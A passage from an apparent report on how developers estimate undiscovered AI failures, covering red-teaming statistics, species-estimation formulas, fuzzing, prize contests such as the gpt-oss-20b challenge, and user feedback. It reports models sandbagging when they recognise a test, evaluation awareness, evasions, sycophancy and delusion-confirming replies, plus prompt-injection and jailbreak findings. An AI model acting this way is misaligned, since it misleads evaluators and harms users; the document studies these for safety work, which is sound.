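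A red-teaming campaign can provide more evidence of safety than a longer benchmark if it is much more likely to produce harmful output from an unsafe model than from an acceptable one. In Kaur's invented example, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or one ninth, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall to one ninth of what they were. If unsafe models fail on 1 in 1,000 benchmark prompts and acceptable models on 1 in 2,000, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds that far.

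A campaign that succeeds against nearly every model is much less informative. If q₀ were 0.85, the ratio would be only two thirds. This is why Kaur objects to red teams that publish only their attack success rate, which corresponds to q₁. Laboratories could measure q₁ by running the campaign on a model known to have the fault, but almost none report the result. The measured q₁ will also be too high if the model under test recognises the campaign (evaluation awareness) and behaves better.

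If an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial because the prompts are not independent tests. Counting them as a hundred trials would make finding no failures look like far stronger evidence than it is.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses a thousand times may still produce a harmful answer on the next attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. With one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. A language model judged which replies were harmful, and over 10,000 replies even rare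 mistakes could inflate this figure. But the same judge flagged a reply to only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its mistakes probably explain little of the rise.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this randomness to make forecasts. For each query they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no harmful reply and still show that some queries came closer than others. As the number of queries grows, so does the highest elicitation probability among them, and extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests a pattern for the growth:

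−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

Here Q(n) is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries, and C and k are constants estimated from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^(−2.67), or 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

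Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the same scores.

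Underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates, although overestimates can waste investigators' time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring formula that lets users decide how much more heavily to penalise one than the other.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they tested, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. Most of their misuse experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, rather than any useful answer. The test queries also came from the same source as the queries they represented, so the experiments did not cover changes in what people ask. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage and updating the forecast during deployment, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new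 uses for a model.

Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They also found a way to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 replies. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often, then weighted each such reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which studied models that use up extreme amounts of computing resources, also found that estimates varied greatly with the model and the mix of prompts.

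Each of these calculations needs a definition of the failure. Jones and colleagues had to name the substances, and Angell and colleagues needed a judge with a standard of harm. If the standard omits a behaviour, replies that show it count as passes, however long the test runs. These methods therefore help with known failures that occur at unexpected rates, but they can miss new kinds of failure entirely.

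### Estimating how many kinds are missing

Ecologists estimate what a survey has missed by looking at the rarest species it found. If nearly every species was seen many times, the survey is probably close to complete. If many were seen only once, the survey probably missed others.

Take an invented collection of 200 reports about an AI system. Staff sort them into 40 kinds of failure, of which 12 appear once and 6 appear twice. Write n for the number of reports, f₁ for the number of kinds seen once and f₂ for the number seen twice. The Good–Turing formula, which grew out of Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next report is of a new kind:

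f₁/n = 12/200 = 6%

To see why, we can remove one of the 200 reports at random and compare it with the other 199. It will look new only if it is the only one of its kind, as 12 of the 200 are.

A second formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen kinds:

f₁²/(2f₂) = 12²/(2 × 6) = 12

Suppose every rare kind has the same expected number of appearances, λ, in a collection of this size. Under the Poisson distribution, the chances that a kind appears zero, one and two times are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. If f₀ rare kinds remain unseen, then f₁ = λf₀ and f₂ = λ²f₀/2, so f₁²/(2f₂) is exactly f₀. In practice some kinds are much rarer than others. The rarest add to f₀ but hardly at all to f₁ or f₂, which makes the result too low. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound. In the example, at least about 12 kinds remain unseen, for a total of 52 or more.

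A manager deciding whether to pay for more searching can also estimate how many of those kinds another m reports would reveal:

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(nf₀ + f₁))^m]

If an estimated 12 kinds of failure remain unseen (f₀ = 12), another 200 reports would be expected to reveal between 7 and 8 of them. That would double the sample, and ecologists advise against extrapolating much further.

All of these numbers depend on how staff sort the reports. If a second reader decides that six of the one-off reports are variants of common failures, f₁ falls to 6 and the Chao1 estimate is 3 unseen kinds. If the reader instead splits three of the pairs into separate kinds, f₁ rises to 18, f₂ falls to 3, and the estimate is 54. A few disagreements over 200 reports can therefore change the estimate greatly, and people can easily disagree about how to sort AI failures. The prompts about violence, for example, could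 count as one discovery or several.

How people report faults can also distort the counts. Users who see that someone has already described a fault may not report it themselves, and a prize that pays only for new finds discourages duplicates. Both reduce the number of pairs and raise the estimate.

### Comparing two independent teams

*Capture–recapture* is another way to estimate the total. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the population they caught the first time.

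Two red teams could do the same with kinds of failure. Suppose one finds 20 kinds, the other finds 15, and 7 are on both lists. The second team found 7 of the first team's 20, or 35%. If it found the same share of everything, its 15 kinds are 35% of the total, which would be about 43. The Chapman formula corrects for small numbers:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = (21 × 16)/8 − 1 = 41

Here n₁ and n₂ are how many kinds of failure each team found, and m is how many both found. Together the teams have found 28 kinds, so about 13 remain undiscovered.

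The formula assumes that the teams search independently. If both use the same published tricks or go for the easiest faults, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. With 12 shared kinds instead of 7, it falls to 25, and the teams, having found 23, might wrongly think they were almost done. The estimate will be too high if staff fail to recognise that two teams have described the same fault in different words. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in counting animals, where errors in reading DNA create "ghost" individuals that are never caught again and so inflate population estimates. If staff recognised only 3 of the 7 shared kinds, the estimate would rise to 83.

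Software inspectors have used the method since Eick and colleagues treated the defects each reviewer found as a separate catch. They applied it to 13 review sessions but could not check the estimates at the time, because they did not know the true number of defects for any session.

### What software testers have learned

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the species formulas to *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds vast numbers of semi-random inputs to software to make it crash. Each input is treated as a captured animal, and the path it takes through the code is treated as its species.

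In one example, a fuzzer ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, which web browsers use to read images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. Twelve hours later the chance was below 1 in a million.

No input had caused a crash. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the Good–Turing figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends using it this way when a campaign finds no crashes. For crashes alone, the rule of three would give a much lower limit, about 5 in 100 million, if the inputs were independent. The Good–Turing limit is higher because it covers all new behaviour, most of it harmless.

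Chao1 did less well at first. From the counts at 12 hours, it gives a total of about 6,370 paths. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had dropped to 5,408, so the early "lower bound" was nearly a thousand too high. Chao1 is a lower bound only on average, and only if the chance of finding each path stays the same. This fuzzer kept changing those chances because it built new inputs from earlier ones that had found new paths.

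Böhme then ran ten campaigns of 100 hours on each of six programs. For four of them, the estimated total was within 10% of its final value after 12 hours, and for the other two after 48. The estimates had stabilized, but they may not have been accurate, since the final value was itself an estimate. A test on libxml2, a program that reads structured text files, provides better evidence. After 100 hours the fuzzer had found about 7,700 paths, which the formula estimated was 66% of the total. After 800 hours, it had found about 10,800. But another campaign seemed to have finished at around 2,000 paths and then suddenly jumped to 2,500.

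Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that when a fuzzer learns as it goes, the standard estimates of remaining risk are systematically and substantially too low. An engineer who trusts them might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer. People who search for AI failures adapt in much the same way. When one person discovers a new trick, others copy it, and a burst of new failures can follow a quiet month.

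The Good–Turing estimate can also be far too high when one input reveals many new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input enters a neglected part of a program and reaches over a thousand new pieces of code. The formula then gives 1,021/100, or more than 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper instead counts the inputs that contain at least one item seen only once, which gives 3 in 100. On real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth. A single long conversation with a chatbot can likewise contain several new failures, so analysts would do better to count conversations than failures.

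Researchers still disagree about when these estimates become reliable. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out to test a proposed rule that an estimate can be trusted once the number of items seen twice reaches the number seen once. Since nobody knows the true total for a real program, they planned to use artificial programs in which every part is reachable. AI developers could similarly test their estimates by planting known faults in a model.

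Even a perfect estimate would cover only failures that the search can find. A red team that writes only in English, for example, can collect reports for years without learning anything about failures in Hindi. The 6% in the example of 200 reports also applies only to the next report from the same sort of user about the same model. Staff would need to start a new count after a new release, or once people start asking a chatbot for personal advice instead of help with code.

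The formulas give every kind of failure equal weight, however much harm it does. The 12 unseen kinds in the example could all be faults in page layout, or one of them could be deadly. If OpenAI had kept such a tally in spring 2025, Allan Brooks's message to its support team would have counted the same as a complaint about a misplaced comma.

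## What have open prize challenges found?

Judges in a prize contest can score serious failures above trivial ones, and a contest can reach people whom a developer would never have hired as testers. Some organisers ask entrants to describe a danger that might arise, and judges decide how plausible and serious it is. These entries can cover disasters that nobody could safely stage, but they are hard to test. Other organisers ask for demonstrated faults, with prompts, outputs or data that the judges can check, though a fault shown to exist may not matter much.

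### OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge, 2023

In autumn 2023 OpenAI launched a contest alongside Preparedness, a new team set up to study catastrophic risks. The company later described the contest as part of its "unknown unknowns" workstream, which Mądry had told the Senate forum about. Up to ten winners would each receive $25,000 in *API credits*, which pay for use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface. OpenAI also promised to publish novel ideas and to look for recruits among the best entrants.

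The entry form, OpenAI's *Preparedness Challenge* (2023), asked people to imagine being a malicious actor with unrestricted access to the company's models for images, speech and transcription, and to describe the most unique misuse that was still probable and potentially catastrophic. OpenAI gave the example of a malicious actor tricking workers at critical infrastructure sites into installing malware that would shut down the power grid. Entrants gave a few short answers, linked to a PDF of at most three pages, and had until 31 December.

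OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, scale of potential damage and clarity. It said that the top ten combined ideas with proofs of concept and explained what AI added to the attack, so the contest rewarded some demonstration even though it was a contest for ideas.

The announcement gives one-line topics for nine of the ten winners. When it launched the contest, OpenAI had named four categories of catastrophic risk: individualised persuasion; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI that copies itself and adapts. The table matches each topic with the closest category.

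| Winning topic | Closest category on OpenAI's list |
|---|---|
| Ransomware attacks, run and scaled up with AI | Cybersecurity |
| Prompt injection, in which planted instructions make a model give dangerous replies | Cybersecurity |
| Causing plane crashes through access to radio frequencies | Cybersecurity, loosely |
| Finding targets for blackmail and scams | Persuasion, loosely |
| Setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country | None |
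| Identifying private information that people discuss or release in public | None |
| Reverse-engineering classified or sensitive information | None |
| Impeding people's access to medical care | None |
| Interfering with a patient's medical dosage | None |

This sorting is rough because a single line rarely shows how an attack would work. For example, a financial crisis would belong under persuasion if it began with false rumours, and a hacked drug pump would belong under cybersecurity.

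OpenAI wrote that the exercise "helped us surface new types of risk". The claim is fair if "new" means that the four headings did not name the target or consequence, but harder to accept if it means that nobody at the company had thought of the danger. Privacy breaches, espionage and scams were all familiar in 2023, and OpenAI did not say which of the topics had surprised its staff.

Most entrants stayed close to the list. Roughly 70% emphasised that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive, through radicalisation, polarisation or political influence. Persuasion was the first of the four categories, and OpenAI was already studying it. If OpenAI had counted the topics that only one entrant raised, it could have used the Good–Turing formula to estimate roughly how likely one more entry was to raise a new topic. It published only the share for the most popular theme.

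OpenAI asked about malicious actors, which also excluded the kind of failure that troubled the company later. Bing's threats, ChatGPT's flattery, the users' delusions and the long-running model's evasions all arose without a malicious actor. None of the nine published topics resembles the delusions.

OpenAI said the results would help it improve its testing and safeguards. The announcement does not name any test that OpenAI added because of a winning entry.

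### The ChatGPT Feedback Contest, 2022

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it invited feedback on "issues that we are not already aware of". It was particularly interested in harm that could happen in ordinary use, without an attacker. People who sent feedback by the end of December could enter a contest for up to twenty prizes of $500 in API credits.

Under the rules of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), three employees would judge entries on three equally weighted criteria. The first, which also decided ties, was insight into harm under real, non-adversarial conditions. The second was novelty, which could mean a new risk, a new remedy, a revised view of how likely a known risk was, or feedback that simply improved OpenAI's understanding of the system. The third rewarded new ways to gather feedback from more kinds of people. An entrant could therefore win without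 reporting any new risk.

Entries had to start from a real output, so they fell somewhere between ideas and demonstrations. The contest's focus on ordinary use suited it to finding the failures that ChatGPT later had. The rules offered the winners' names by email to anyone who asked within 60 days, but OpenAI appears not to have published the results, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the contest caught any early signs of those failures.

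### Twitter's algorithmic bias bounty, 2021

Twitter's contest was the clearest success among these, though it tested a much simpler system. Twitter's *saliency model* predicted which part of a picture people would look at first, so that the site could crop the picture around it. In autumn 2020 users showed that the model favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter's own study confirmed that the model treated people unequally, and in May 2021 the company began to show most photos uncropped and released the code.

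That summer, Twitter offered outsiders prizes for finding harms "beyond what we identified ourselves" (*Algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, 2021). Entrants had one week, from 30 July to 6 August, and a panel of four judges helped to review the entries. Kayser-Bril reported in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that more than 30 individuals and teams entered, including a high-school student, and that five winners shared $7,000. The first prize was $3,500, according to The Next Web (2021).

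The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered faces step by step and found that the model favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine ones. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the other entries. The second-placed entry showed that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos, and also looked at group photos that included people with disabilities. The third found that the model favoured English over Arabic script in memes. A prize for innovation went to an entry showing that the model also favoured emojis with lighter skin. The last prize went to a simple way to stop the model from cropping an image.

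Twitter already knew about biases involving skin colour and gender. Its earlier work had not covered age, disability or script, so the contest found new cases of a known kind of harm. Several people found the same cases, and the company said the entries also confirmed some of its own results. Kendra Clarke, of Twitter's ethics team, said at the awards that finding all these biases "would have taken us a year".

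Some losing entries may have found problems that were just as new. One of them, *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, tested pictures of homes and possessions from families with different incomes. The model favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects, which the report describes as a possible class bias. Twitter's account of the winners does not mention class.

Twitter had already decided to rely less on automatic cropping, so the findings had little effect on that decision. The company said it would use the contest's scoring system in its own risk assessments and hoped that others who used saliency models would learn from the results.

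### The Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022

Language models usually improve at a task as developers train larger ones on more text, but on some tasks they get worse, which is called *inverse scaling*. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize wanted examples because training may encourage a fault that grows with scale, in which case the fault would be worse in the next model.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, which ran in two rounds from 27 June to 27 October 2022. Entrants submitted a task of at least 300 questions with correct answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organisers then ran the best tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants could not have tuned their questions to. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, because a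 task with its answers reversed would also appear to show inverse scaling. People agreed with the given answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

Sources differ on the number of entries. McKenzie and colleagues count 99, with 50 in the first round and 49 in the second. In posts at the time, the organisers reported 43 entries for the first round (*Inverse Scaling Prize*) and more than 80 unique entries overall (*Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*). Entrants could resubmit improved work, which probably explains some of the gap.

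The prize pool allowed for one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes and nothing higher, about $55,000 of a possible $250,000. Many tasks showed inverse scaling, but the entrants had not shown that it would cause serious problems in real life.

In one winning task, the model had to write a quotation that began "Absence makes the heart grow" and ended in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", because they had learned the saying better. Another winning task gave examples in which every sensible bet had won and every foolish one had lost, then asked the model to judge a foolish bet that had happened to win. Small models guessed, while larger ones picked up the misleading pattern and judged the bet by its outcome.

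The prize produced new examples of inverse scaling, which researchers had reported before the contest, for instance on questions about common misconceptions. McKenzie and colleagues grouped the new examples by four likely causes and published the data, which let other researchers test later models.

### Did the prize-winning effects last?

Researchers soon ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters, and performance recovered at the largest sizes on 7 of them. McKenzie and colleagues add that on three of those seven, the largest PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. A recovery makes sense for some tasks because they resemble an easier task. A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the easier task and gets the answer wrong, and a large enough model does the task it was given.

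GPT-4 got every answer right on the bets and almost every one on two other winning tasks. But it failed the test of famous quotations, doing worse than every GPT-3 model.

Some of the original results were also weaker than they looked. In a prize-winning logic task, small models scored near 100% and large ones near 0%. A reader of the organisers' post noticed that the correct answer was always "yes". Scores would have fallen just as far if small models always said "yes" and large ones always said "no", and McKenzie and colleagues accept this as a limitation.

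They expected prompt injection to remain a problem the longest, because models learn to follow instructions but have no reliable way to tell who gave them. Work on prompt injection won again in OpenAI's contest a year later.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the tasks. Letting these models reason for longer mostly improved their answers or made no difference. The experiment varied reasoning length, not model size, so it does not directly test the original claim.

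Researchers have continued to find inverse scaling outside the contest. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it on 7.7% of standard benchmark problems and traced it to large models overthinking, which a change of prompt could correct. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) covers models that also read images and lists 13 kinds of task on which larger models did worse in at least three of four model families. The contest's organisers picked a good question, even though most of the winning examples soon went out of date.

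### The gpt-oss-20b challenge, 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming* (2025) reported that before the release, staff had fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, two areas on the company's list of dangers. OpenAI offered the public $500,000 in prizes for finding other, previously undetected problems in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b.

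*Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) sets out the rules of a prize challenge on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Entrants had three weeks and could submit up to five findings. The organisers suggested nine topics, including deception, sabotage, sandbagging and evaluation awareness. Ten winners would get $50,000 each. The judges came from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

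Far more people signed up than finished. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from a machine-learning centre in Munich, gives more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries. A copy of the rules, saved during the contest, shows only 207 entries, so most entrants seem to have submitted late.

Holistic AI (2025), which won one of the ten prizes with University College London, reported weaknesses that appeared only when the model worked as an agent, with tools and memory. One type of attack succeeded 67% of the time in that setting and never worked on the model alone. Holistic AI sells software for overseeing AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but the comparison is useful because developers often test the model by itself. The MCML team, which reached the top 20, reported systematic weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model reasoning about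 whether to answer.

Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* singles out an entry showing that gpt-oss could mistake a user's text for its own reasoning about the rules. The same weakness appeared in o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Durner received an honourable mention for work on gpt-oss sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) when it recognises a test.

OpenAI's suggested topics included sandbagging, evaluation awareness and the misuse of tools, so these findings are best described as new routes to harms it had already named. They can still be valuable, particularly if the same routes work on other models.

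Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, objected that OpenAI had not clearly told entrants which faults it already knew about. Weedon also noted that the organisers put little emphasis on common worries such as people forming harmful attachments to chatbots. The contest opened one day after OpenAI's first public admission about the delusions.

Fifteen teams presented their work at an online workshop in October. OpenAI justified the contest by arguing that each new issue could become a reusable test and each new exploit could lead to a stronger defence. Weedon asked the company to report which findings had led to changes.

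### Bounties for named faults

Bug bounties in computer security usually stay open longer than contests and pay for each valid find. OpenAI started one in April 2023, but according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, it covered faults in things like cloud systems and plugins, not problems with the language models themselves.

More recent bounties do cover the models, but they may pay only for harms the company has already listed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* opened for applications in April 2026. It offered $25,000 to the first vetted expert to find a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer five questions about biological safety.

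This narrow target makes judging easy, since judges only need to check whether the jailbreak gets all five answers. But an expert who found some other danger would not qualify for the main prize. Participants also had to keep their prompts and findings confidential, which is sensible for biological weapons but prevents other developers from learning from the results. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a broader design, in which organisers at the DEF CON hackers' conference paid for reports of major flaws in a model.

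### How prize rules affect novelty

| Contest | Time allowed | Largest prize awarded or offered | Average prize money per entry | Role of novelty in judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | 1 week | $3,500 | About $230 | Entrants had to go beyond Twitter's own findings |
| Inverse Scaling, 2022 | 4 months | $5,000 awarded, $100,000 offered | About $560 | Prizes depended on the strength and importance of the effect |
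| ChatGPT feedback, 2022 | 1 month | $500 in credits | Unknown | Part of one criterion out of three |
| Preparedness, 2023 | About 2 months | $25,000 in credits | Unknown | One criterion out of four |
| gpt-oss-20b, 2025 | 3 weeks | $50,000 | About $830 | One score out of five for each finding |

In the gpt-oss-20b contest, judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and insight into method. If they simply added the scores, a well-engineered variation on a known fault could beat a completely new class of fault, although the organisers had asked for something new. For example, both findings might get 5 for severity and 5 for breadth. The variation might then get 1 for novelty, 10 for reproducibility and 5 for insight, for a total of 26. If an entrant had stumbled on the new fault and could reproduce it only with manual adjustments, it might get 10,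 1 and 1 on the same three criteria, for a total of 22.

Organisers have good reason to reward reproducibility, because without strict standards they would pay for spurious results. Durner reported in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that results varied greatly between runs and between the companies that hosted the model. After the contest, Durner also had to correct a chart because a mistake in the baseline had reversed the direction of an effect.

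But those standards favour faults that show up quickly. Allan Brooks's delusion took weeks to develop, and no entrant could have turned it into a script that gives the same result every time. The Inverse Scaling Prize may have had a similar effect because its format, hundreds of questions with fixed answers, suits word puzzles. The organisers found that the puzzles gave too little evidence of real harm to deserve the larger prizes. Even Kulynych, who won Twitter's contest, said in *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms* that entrants would need more time to do good work.

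It is also hard to recognise whether a finding is new, because judges have to know what others have already found. Employees who know the company's private list may be the only ones able to tell. In the ChatGPT contest, all three judges worked for OpenAI, so outsiders had to trust their judgement. The mixed panel for gpt-oss-20b was more independent but may have known less about OpenAI's internal tests. Twitter said that writing a scoring system was the hardest part, because it had to be specific enough to compare entries without excluding harms nobody had imagined. The choice of winners also depends on the judges' taste. After a 2023 contest for essays on AI risk, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wrote that it could easily imagine another reasonable panel choosing different winners.

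The wording of the call can influence where people look. Feffer, Qian and colleagues tested this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), using AI models as the red team. They rewrote five real sets of instructions to name three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and collected 20,812 usable results against five target models. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not, but this compares different original sets, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

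Feffer and colleagues conclude that the people who write the instructions largely decide which risks a red team covers. They measured how often attacks worked, not how new they were, and human entrants may react differently. Still, OpenAI's form for the Preparedness Challenge gave one example, about deceiving workers, and most entrants then wrote about persuasion. The example may have encouraged them, although AI-generated propaganda was already a popular worry. OpenAI also asked for a misuse that was both unique and probable, which was difficult because the dangers that seem most probable are often already well known.

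Prizes also affect who takes part. API credits are worth most to people who already build with the company's models, and much less to a psychiatric nurse or a teacher, who might be the first to notice a new kind of harm to patients or pupils. Cash is useful to more people, but Twitter offered only $7,000. Kayser-Bril pointed out that this was about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, that some 25 entrants received nothing, and that the average payment for a security bug was over $10,000.

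Prize challenges appeal to organisers partly because a company can get hundreds of attempts for less than the cost of a small team. OpenAI argued that subtle or deeply hidden faults are easier to find with "thousands of independent minds attacking from novel angles". Twitter's results support this claim best, because people without a background in machine learning did well and drew attention to groups that researchers had neglected. Those entrants also had an unusually easy system to study, because they could run the cropping model themselves, change one feature of a picture and see at once whether the crop moved.

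## What do feedback forms and complaints catch?

Complaints can reveal failures that no tester imagined, because most people who use feedback buttons and complaint forms were trying to do something else when the system went wrong. These channels also stay open all year, whereas a prize contest lasts a few weeks and attracts people who want to look for faults. They still miss problems because few users complain, many forms have no place for an unfamiliar problem, and some harms feel pleasant at the time.

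### From a click to a new test

Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Clicking thumbs-down often opens a menu of reasons, sometimes with a box for comments, and users with more complicated problems can write to the support team. Makers of downloadable models cannot see conversations on other people's computers, so they need other ways to receive reports. Meta's documentation for its Llama models lists separate contacts for technical problems, risky output, security flaws and breaches of its usage rules. A report of risky output should ideally include the prompt, the version of the model and any changes made to it, since Meta's staff may otherwise be unable to reproduce the problem.

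Meta has also published an unusually full account of what can happen to feedback. In August 2022 it put a chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes how users who gave a reply a thumbs-down could mark it as off-topic, nonsensical, inappropriate or "other" in a multiple-choice menu, and then write a comment.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened after users marked 2,272 messages as inappropriate. Three paid workers checked each message, and the majority decided whether it was bad. Engineers used these judgements to retrain a classifier that recognises unsafe messages, then ran it on the stored conversations to find more. They taught the model to change the subject in such cases. They also used the conversations to build a safety test, graded from ordinary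 to very hostile. On the most hostile part, a small version of the original model replied safely 64.2% of the time, and the best retrained version did so 99.8% of the time.

The feedback form's menu already included inappropriate remarks, and a menu can record only the harms that its writers listed. If a chatbot persuades someone that they have a divine mission, its replies may be polite, grammatical and on topic, so a user who reports them has to pick a misleading reason or choose "other".

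At Meta, "other" was also the hardest category to interpret. The paid workers thought 70.5% of the messages marked "other" were good, compared with 45.8% of those marked inappropriate. Users may have clicked "other" carelessly, or they may have objected to something the workers didn't notice. The written comments might have shown which, but Xu and colleagues did not use them.

The engineers also tried discarding every rating from users who often disagreed with a model's predictions. This makes sense in training, since some users were careless or wanted to trick the bot, and it raised the accuracy of the model that predicts ratings from 80.7% to 82.0%. But it risks missing new problems, because a user who is the only one to notice a problem will also disagree with the predictions.

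Written comments can describe a harm that nobody has named, provided the reader doesn't immediately sort them into existing categories. Researchers who study complaints inside conversations often do sort them this way. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), for instance, starts from labels that divide users' remarks into positive feedback and four types of negative feedback. These labels make the remarks easier to count, but they reduce free text to a fixed set of options.

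### How many people respond

About 31% of the BlenderBot users rated at least one message, and 19% of conversations contained a rating. These people had come to try out a research project and may have been unusually willing to help. People at work seem to give less feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 regular users of a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, they rated about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%, and 2% of their conversations contained a rating.

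The developers showed their feelings much more often in what they typed next. About 8% of their messages contained praise or annoyance, and annoyance, such as "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", was far more common. An AI judge can find such reactions in usage records.

People who give up on a product also stop rating it, so later feedback comes disproportionately from those who can live with its faults. A lack of complaints therefore does not mean that users are satisfied. Developers who wrote more negatively in the first weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant later (a correlation of 0.15).

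Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of how much users leave unreported. Users marked 0.10% of the bot's messages as inappropriate, and the paid workers agreed that about 54% of those were bad. When the workers judged a sample of the bot's messages, they found 1.1% inappropriate. The share of inappropriate messages that users reported was therefore at most about

0.10% × 0.54 / 1.1% ≈ 5%

The number of reports was also a poor guide to where the problem was worst. Meta separated ordinary conversations from adversarial ones, in which people insulted or provoked the bot. The workers found inappropriate replies four times as often in the adversarial conversations (2.4% against 0.59%), but users marked replies at almost the same rate in both, perhaps because people who provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive have little reason to report it.

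### When users like what harms them

Some people do not complain because they do not know anything is wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person *disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

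They rated three kinds. In the first, Claude might distort the user's view of reality, for example by writing "CONFIRMED" in reply to a theory about being under surveillance. In the second, the user asks Claude to make moral judgements for them. In the third, the user hands over personal decisions or actions to Claude. For example, some people asked Claude to write their romantic messages in full, and it supplied the text, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending.

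A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from none to severe for each kind. Finally, the researchers used Clio to group and summarise descriptions of similar behaviour, which protected users' privacy.

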